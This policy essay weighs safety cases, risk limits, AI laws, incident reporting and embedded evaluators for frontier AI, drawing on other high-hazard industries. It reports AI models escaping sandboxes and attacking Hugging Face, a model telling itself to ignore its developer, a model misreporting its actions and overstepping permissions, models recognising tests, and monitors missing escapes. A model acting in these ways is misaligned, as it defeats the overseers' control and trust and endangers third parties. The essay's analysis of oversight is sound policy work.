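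Control Room addresses part of that failure. It blocks further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and if the service breaks down, no job gets any output. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system gives the instruction, and most of the delay in September came before that point. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

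A test of the monitor would also need many examples. If the monitor caught all of 200 staged violations, the rule used for the gas tanks would show only that its miss rate was at most 1.5 per cent (3 ÷ 200), at 95 per cent confidence. That bound would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour tested, and a new kind might be much harder to catch.

Incident reports can supply more realistic evidence if they give the number of outputs checked as well as the number of problems found. In one of six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed, a model wrote instructions to itself, such as to ignore its developer's messages, in 27 of its summaries. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* does not give the number of summaries that OpenAI checked. 27 in 1,000 would be far more worrying than 27 in 10 million. thezvi wants OpenAI to count attempts as incidents even when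 a safeguard blocks them or the model gives up. This would provide more data, as the NRC's precursor programme does for reactors.

### No stated limit

None of the items appears to state an acceptable level of risk. The blocking levels for test recognition come closest, because they set a number that can stop a run, but they limit only a proxy for harm. The guidelines also include an item on whether the list of remaining risks is complete. A complete list would help a reviewer, who would still need to know how much remaining risk is too much. thezvi also distrusts listing risks one by one, which leaves the old problem of the "other" category, the risks that nobody listed.

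OpenAI's wider policy does not set an acceptable level of risk either. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but under the *Preparedness Framework* itself the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, so they decide what is sufficient.

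The framework's thresholds are based on capability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The level determines when OpenAI must add stronger safeguards, but it doesn't set a limit on how often those safeguards may fail.

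On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next words a geometric mean probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe, but two models with the same perplexity could have very different aims and safeguards.

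Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox 1,000 times during a training run, 1% of its attempts succeed, and the monitor misses 5% of escapes. The model would escape ten times on average, and an average of 0.5 escapes would go unnoticed. If a model capable of escaping is also better at hiding, the monitor might miss half of the escapes, or five. OpenAI would still have to estimate the harm from an unnoticed escape and decide how many it could accept.

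People outside the company have suggested limits. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that developers should do RL only if they can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. No finite test can prove that the rate of interference is zero, so in practice developers would need either a very low limit on that rate or complete physical isolation. thezvi would accept some damage if the maximum were well within what OpenAI could pay for, and OpenAI did pay. This standard is clearer than "sufficiently minimize", but it depends on knowing the worst case.

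### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

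OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6 Astra's successor is evidence that internal standards can stop a release, but it is less clear how demanding those standards are. Astra had been out for less than a month, so skipping its successor was probably a smaller sacrifice than withdrawing the company's only new model would have been. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the same base model in future training.

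The decision doesn't show how much risk GPT-6.1 Astra posed, or that GPT-6 Astra is safe enough. Jain compared the two models, and a comparison can show that one is worse without showing that either is acceptable. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last also would not keep the risk constant. If two successive models each overstepped their permissions once in 1,000 tasks, but users gave the newer one twice as many tasks, violations would double, and a more capable model could do more damage each time.

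One cancelled release is also a small sample. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, has argued that the company moves from launch to launch without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. The two training pauses are stronger evidence that OpenAI will accept delay, and OpenAI says the second came at "a real competitive cost". But both pauses followed an escape, whereas a safety case should stop a dangerous run before the model escapes. OpenAI does not appear to have reported any run that a safety case stopped in this way.

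## What AI laws ask for: a documented process or an acceptable level of risk

OpenAI's training guidelines don't set an acceptable level of risk, and AI laws also mostly leave the developer to choose one. The table compares three laws with two proposals, one from Anthropic and one from a committee of British MPs. None of the three laws sets a maximum probability of harm.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must show | Who sets the acceptable level | Who checks | If the answer is unsatisfactory |
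|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It has assessed systemic risks and made them acceptable | The developer, who must justify it | Outside evaluators in most cases; the European Commission | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California's SB 53 | It has published a safety framework and follows it | The developer | The attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
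| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer | A new state office and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | It has tested its models and published the findings | Congress, in part | Independent evaluators and the federal government | The government can block release |
| British committee's proposal | Its safety claims are sound | Ministers | Independent evaluators and a new regulator | Delay, prohibition or suspension |

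### Europe: the developer writes the criteria

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls in this category. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, provides much of it. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

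Under the Code, a developer always has to consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If it finds any of them unacceptable, it must reduce that risk before going ahead. This is a rule about risk, but the developer sets the criteria for what counts as acceptable. It usually defines tiers of capability, says which tiers are too dangerous, adds a safety margin and explains its choice.

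Suppose two developers measure what share of practice break-ins a novice can complete with a model's help. The first accepts up to 20 per cent and the second up to 50 per cent. If novices complete 35 per cent, the model fails at the first company and passes at the second, though both may have followed the Code. Many such limits predate the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, that developers can adapt.

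The Code's Measure 3.3 requires developers to model how each risk could lead to harm, using "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what these are. The resulting estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words, so Anthropic's "low" would be acceptable in form. If a developer wrote out a few scenarios instead of building a model like SaferAI's, the Commission would find it hard to prove that this was inadequate. One advantage of the vague wording is that if a company publishes a clearly better method, others may have to match it even if the Code doesn't change.

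When a developer releases a model, it sends the Commission a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally have tested the model too, with exceptions such as when the developer can't find anyone qualified. Because these evaluators examine the model as well as the paperwork, the European system does involve assessing risk, although the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

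A Model Report has much in common with a safety case. But an offshore operator had to wait for HSE to accept its safety case, whereas an AI developer can release its model without the Commission's approval.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission rejected one developer's criteria as too lenient, other developers could infer roughly what level of risk it would accept.

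These powers may come too late to prevent harm that occurs before a model's release. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and both were being tested at the time.

### American states: keeping one's own promises

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer decides which capabilities would create such a risk and what to do about them.

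*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. It also gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

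The attorney general can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This makes the framework's promises more credible, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A company that commits to pausing at a certain test score can be fined if it carries on, while one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures" is much less likely to be fined.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the state one way to challenge a risk estimate, though a rating as vague as "very low" would be hard to challenge.

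American legislators have considered a stricter standard. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in its RAISE Act in 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it and brought the law close to California's current law. "Unreasonable" is as vague as the top claim in Waymo's safety case, but it would have let a court consider whether a model was too dangerous, whereas under the present laws a court would mainly consider whether the company did what it said.

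### What an auditor would test

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired the Illinois law. SB 1047 would have had auditors check compliance with the bill. The Illinois auditors will therefore probably check whether a developer followed its framework and the law, rather than assess how much risk its models pose.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The auditor finds that the developer ran the tests properly, that the model solved 55 per cent and that the developer added no safeguards. The developer passes the audit, which does not assess whether a model that solves 55 per cent is already dangerous.

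Such an audit would still be useful. For example, an auditor who compared Anthropic's filter records with its promises might have noticed sooner that the company was not filtering its contractors' exchanges.

California passed two more laws in 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors. Any serious check requires qualified outsiders, but they also need a standard to check against. If that standard is the developer's own framework, even an excellent auditor can only confirm that the developer followed it.

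### Federal proposals and a voluntary accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no legal penalty.

Anthropic has proposed a stronger bill to Congress. The draft would let the government block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely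 review the models.

These figures, like the similar ones in SB 53, describe the severity of an event but not its probability. Suppose officials think there is a one-in-500 chance that a model will help someone kill 50 people in the next year. They could not decide from the bill's figures whether to block it. The word "imminently" suggests a high probability. If that is what it means, the government would have to allow many models whose risks no nuclear or aviation regulator would tolerate. A complete limit needs a probability and a period as well as a number of deaths, all of which Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case included.

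A regulator with the power to block releases also needs enough staff to use it. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a US framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. If developers submitted ten models and CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time, six would be released without evaluation. The framework also left "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term.

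### Britain: a committee asks ministers to set the limit

Britain has no law on frontier AI. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so it can't require developers to cooperate or act on the results. Its access isn't guaranteed either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. A minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

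OpenAI's representative told a House of Commons committee that the company could pause training or deployment if AISI or the intelligence services warned it about a model. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw the model in that case if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they don't always control a model that another company is running, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report. In each case the developer would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

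The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and the fifth is the lack of safety evidence before release. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, MPs had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

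The committee wants ministers to set the thresholds for which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the thresholds. The committee also says companies and the public are entitled to know who set a threshold, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

Before release, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. These requirements and powers are much closer to the offshore safety case than anything in American law is. The committee leaves ministers to set the risk limit, which is the hardest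 part.

The government does not appear to have replied formally yet. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee only that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from senior MPs, including the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, and called for an international agreement on four "guardrails": people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should be a force for good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting.

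In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that his committee's report had set out many of these principles. The report did cover incident reporting and independent checks, but the four guardrails include neither an acceptable level of risk nor a power to refuse a release. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, had also called for government action in September, mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. A British AI law would therefore have to deal with much more than catastrophes.

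### Whether the law should contain a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024), the standard treatment of this question, distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as the most a model may raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do without further safeguards. Risk thresholds are better founded because they refer to the harm people care about, but they are much harder to check.

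They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the latter when making decisions. The NRC did something similar when it adopted a benchmark for core damage to stand in for its safety goals.

Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, and 100 criminal groups might use the model. If the model raises each group's chance of success by one in 50,000, the total increase is about 0.2 points, which is above the limit. If a weaker model raises it by one in 200,000, the total is 0.05 points, which is acceptable. The capability threshold should therefore lie somewhere between the two models. But if there are 300 groups, the weaker model's total is 0.15 points, and it should fail too. The capability threshold is easy to apply, but its accuracy depends on estimates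 such as the number of groups.

The best argument for putting the risk threshold in law is that a developer gains from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most appropriate people to set the threshold in the long run. A common limit would also keep companies from loosening their own limits to match the most permissive competitor. It would force a public debate about how much risk is tolerable, which companies now decide in private, if at all.

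Opponents doubt that anyone can apply such a limit yet. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI risk management is too young for the rigour of nuclear power, and that reaching maturity through research alone could take decades. He would have companies publish rough commitments, test them and keep improving them. He thinks critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

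This was a reasonable plan for 2024, and it helped produce the risk reports and reviews that followed. But companies can also weaken their commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Without an outside limit, repeated revision can make companies better at measuring risk and also more willing to accept it.

A legal limit on risk would give developers the same incentive to lower their estimates that the German banks had. The limit can also become a target, since a company just below it has no legal reason to reduce the risk further. British law provides a reason by adding the ALARP duty to its fixed limits.

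Some lawyers and ethicists prefer red lines. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some things outright instead of managing the risk. Red lines are attractive where estimates are poor because they don't require a probability, but they still require a test of what crosses the line. A ban on models that can help build a biological weapon could cover almost any model with some knowledge of biology, so the law would still have to set a threshold for how much help is too much.

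Much of the disagreement is about where numerical limits should be set. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes putting technical thresholds in an Act of Parliament, because AI changes too quickly, and would leave them to a competent authority with enough resources. This is sensible for test scores, which may be out of date within months. But the tolerable chance of a disaster need not change when a new model comes out, so ministers could set it and let the regulator keep revising the tests.

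### Incidents that nobody has to report

Regulators need to know how often incidents happen to improve a risk threshold or check a developer's estimate. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, argues that current laws don't provide this information. The public learned of that year's break-ins from independent researchers, government testers, the companies attacked and developers' voluntary disclosures.

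California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. SB 53 generally counts an incident as critical only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer therefore may not have to tell the state when its model escapes from its sandbox and breaks into another company.

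OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with competitors.

GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The British committee also wants near misses reported. Suppose one escape in 200 injures someone, and escapes rise from 20 to 40 a year. A regulator that heard about every escape would notice the increase at once. If it heard only about injuries, it could expect one report every five years instead of one every ten, and would not know that anything had changed.

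GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure they fix the fault. To encourage early and candid reports, it would pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that come forward. In California, a company that reports an escape may be supplying evidence that it broke its own framework, and such protection would remove this incentive to stay silent. But if the protection is too broad, a company could avoid a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

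Lawmakers would also have to define a near miss. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that writing such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report was still not settled.

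## Institutions that keep risk estimates separate from proof of compliance

The table compares the cases from the earlier sections, using the questions set at the start. Offshore platforms and the Nimrod share a row.

| Case | Top claim | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can refuse | What outcome data come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors | Core damage is rare enough and the fixed rules are met | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The same commission | A few core melts, many near misses |
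| Offshore platforms; Nimrod | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The law and HSE; the Ministry of Defence | HSE; the ministry itself | Leaks and accidents |
| Airliner software | The worse a failure, the less likely it is | FAA | FAA, which delegates much of the checking | Crashes and incidents |
| Bank models | Capital covers all but the rarest losses | Basel Committee and national regulators | Bank supervisors | Daily trading losses, yearly defaults |
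| Driverless cars | No unreasonable risk | Mostly the company | In California, the DMV | Crash reports, some mileage |
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | The model can't cause severe harm | The developer | The developer | None published |
| SaferAI's risk models | None; they estimate a yearly loss | Nobody | Nobody | Patchy records of cybercrime |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Risk from misalignment is "low" | The developer | The developer | Incidents it notices and discloses |
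| OpenAI's training safety cases | The safeguards are sufficient | The developer | Its senior leaders | Escapes and alerts it discloses |
| AI laws | Risk is acceptable (EU); the framework was followed (California) | The developer | Nobody before release | Serious incidents, narrowly defined |

All the cases in the first four rows except the Nimrod have an outside body that sets the limit and can refuse. That was not enough for the 737 MAX or the German banks, because Boeing itself judged that MCAS was not dangerous and the banks supplied their own default rates. A regulator also has to stop people who want a particular decision from shaping the risk estimate used to make it.

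### Assessment and decision

American regulators faced this problem around 1980 with chemicals that might cause cancer. Critics accused them of fitting the science to decisions they had already made, and industry groups wanted a separate body to do the science. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report distinguished between estimating how large a risk is (risk assessment) and weighing that risk against costs, law and public values (risk management).

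An official who keeps the risk estimate separate from the decision can say that a chemical will probably cause ten cancers a year and that the government should allow it anyway. If officials combine the two, one who wants to allow the chemical has a reason to report one cancer instead of ten. A developer that claims its own model is "acceptably safe" is in a similar position, since it can support the claim by lowering the estimate or by raising the level of risk it accepts.

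The council's committee did not want a separate agency, because assessors cut off from regulators might produce work that nobody could use. It asked regulators to publish a written assessment before each decision and to agree in advance on what to assume when evidence is lacking. For example, they would have to decide whether a tumour in a mouse given a very large dose predicts cancer in a person exposed to a trace amount. Assessors could then no longer pick whichever assumption suited a particular case. AI developers have no such agreed rule for how much a failed test should count when the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

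Some agencies treated the distinction as a strict separation between assessors and officials. By 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency had spent more than a decade on some assessments, which did not always address the choices its officials faced. The council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) therefore recommended that officials and assessors agree at the start on which options to compare, but it still barred officials from influencing the results.

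Asking assessors to compare safety measures makes assessment faster and more useful. An assessor who is asked only how dangerous an AI model is may spend months on an estimate that nobody trusts. If the question is whether cutting off internet access would reduce the risk more than adding a second monitor, a rough risk model may be enough, because many of its errors affect both options equally and cancel out.

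### Limits, reviewers and fixed requirements

A firm that sets its own risk limit can pass by changing either the estimate or the limit. If someone outside the firm sets the limit, the firm can change only the estimate, so checking the estimate becomes more important.

The reviewer needs enough staff, access to the evidence and the power to refuse. HSE had all three, and its objections led to some costly changes to platforms. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but knew too little about MCAS to see why it should. METR has had access to the evidence but no power to delay a release. For its review of Anthropic's February report, it received a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public version omits, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

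Fixed requirements limit the damage when the reviewer and the estimate are both wrong. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine such requirements with calculated risk. A reactor's owner has to build a containment structure however low the calculated risk is, so arguing over the calculation's inputs can't get the owner out of that requirement.

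AI developers can't yet offer strong guarantees of this type about a model itself, but some requirements could apply to the environment it runs in. For example, a rule against giving any frontier model live internet access during training would not depend on an estimate of the model's aims. OpenAI adopted this practice after the Hugging Face attack but could abandon it.

### Scoring estimates

Regulators can discourage underestimates of risk by comparing estimates with what happens. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

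Suppose a developer believes a model has a 10 per cent chance of escaping its sandbox in the next three months. If it reports 10 per cent, it should expect an average score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²). If it reports 2 per cent to look safer, it should expect a worse score of about 0.096 (0.1 × 0.98² + 0.9 × 0.02²). Over many forecasts, a developer can expect to score better by reporting the probabilities it believes.

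The penalty almost disappears for rare events. If a developer believed the chance of a catastrophe was one in 1,000 but reported one in a million, its average score would worsen by only about a millionth. Regulators would therefore have to score forecasts of common events, such as how many escapes a monitor will miss in staged tests. A good record on those forecasts is some evidence of competence and candour, but it does not validate the developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

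### Reports and investigations

Scoring depends on people reporting failures, and they may not report ones that could get them fired. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

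The FAA started a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names before passing anything on, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs. Compulsory reports, such as those for driverless cars, are better for calculating rates, but the voluntary scheme is good at revealing hazards that nobody had listed.

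Accident investigators also need some distance from the regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to an accident. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so it was free to criticise assumptions about pilots that the FAA had accepted in the 737 MAX case. The NTSB can't write rules or impose fines, and parties suing for damages can't use its accident reports as evidence, so people have less reason to withhold information from it than from a prosecutor. Britain relied on one-off inquiries for Piper Alpha and the Nimrod. These were thorough, but governments usually order such inquiries only after many people have died.

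### When performance-based rules fail

Under performance-based rules, a regulator can measure the result and ignore the firm's argument. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that these rules work only as well as the regulator's measurements. If the regulator measures a proxy, firms may satisfy the proxy without fixing the underlying problem.

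From 2009, Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States with software designed to recognise the official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Makers of diesel truck engines had done something similar in the 1990s. Engineers had to program this deception, but an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently without anyone having intended it. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Monitoring a model in real use can likewise reveal behaviour that additional laboratory tests might miss.

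New Zealand's leaky buildings show what can happen when results take years to appear. The country's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed instructions with goals, such as keeping water out through the outside walls and making most structural parts last at least 50 years. Builders adopted new styles with flat roofs, narrow eaves and smooth cladding, often over untreated timber. Water got behind the cladding and the frames rotted. In 2009 consultants estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and the damage would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

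An inspector can't watch a new wall for 50 years, so approval depended on someone's judgement that the design would work. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May blamed the failures on weak accountability more than on the idea of setting goals. Local councils and private certifiers shared responsibility for approving buildings, builders could choose the certifier, and no one was clearly responsible for checking whether the new methods kept water out. The AI equivalent would be a developer that chooses its own evaluator and promises an outcome that nobody can observe before release.

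The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) advises regulators to stop treating "prescriptive" versus "performance-based" as the main choice. It instead classifies rules by whether they require particular actions or particular results, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. Rules that require a relief valve and rules that require a safety case both require actions, but the valve addresses one link, while the safety case addresses the whole problem by making the firm analyse and manage its risks.

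The academies concluded that no type of rule was best everywhere. Broad duties to manage risk suit complicated and varied operations, if the firms can do the analysis and the regulator can judge it. The academies also warned that disasters in these industries are so rare that it is hard to show whether such duties prevent them. This supports Leveson's complaint about evidence for safety cases, but not a return to detailed rules.

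### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have tried to strengthen outside review without waiting for a regulator. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access".

Evaluators had previously worked quickly and with much less information. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists tests that lasted from less than a week to about two weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited time and access make evaluations less rigorous. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

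Companies could also require edits to the published results. When METR (2025) wrote up its review of OpenAI's tests for the gpt-oss models, OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft, but this did not change METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is a clear improvement. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

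Anthropic has three tiers of access. Only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest, needs the company's approval to publish.

In Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access accurately but is misleading about its authority. Bank examiners work for a government body that has a legal right to the bank's records and can restrict its business, whereas METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

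Banking also shows a danger of working so closely with a firm. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by David Beim of Columbia University, found that New York Fed examiners were often too deferential to the banks they supervised. An evaluator who works in the same office as a developer's staff may come to adopt their assumptions, and one who wants to be invited back has another reason to defer to the developer.

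Financial ties between a developer and its evaluator can make this worse. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against combining the evaluator's job with other significant business.

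### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether the models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether monitors would catch them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

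Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. This is useful engineering help, but closer to consulting than to an independent check. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce will have access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it had proposed.

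The rules on talking to staff are the weakest part. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. This rule is almost the reverse of NASA's scheme, which keeps a pilot's name from the agency that could punish the pilot. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

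OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who find a serious problem may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about it.

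Outsiders with access can still find faults that a developer has missed. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But reviews by people who can't delay anything often come late. METR's *Updates* dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report to about ten and twelve weeks after the report.

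### Which features AI has

| Feature | Position at the end of November 2026 | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set by someone other than the developer | A British committee has proposed it | No |
| Reviewer with staff, access and power to refuse | METR has access at Anthropic; the European Commission can order a recall after release | In part |
| Compulsory reports of failures and near misses | Required for some serious incidents, but seldom for near misses | In part |
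| Scoring of past estimates | Developers mostly rate catastrophic risk in words | No |
| Protection for people who report high risk | California protects some employees | In part |
| Investigator separate from the regulator | Companies invite investigators and set their terms | No |
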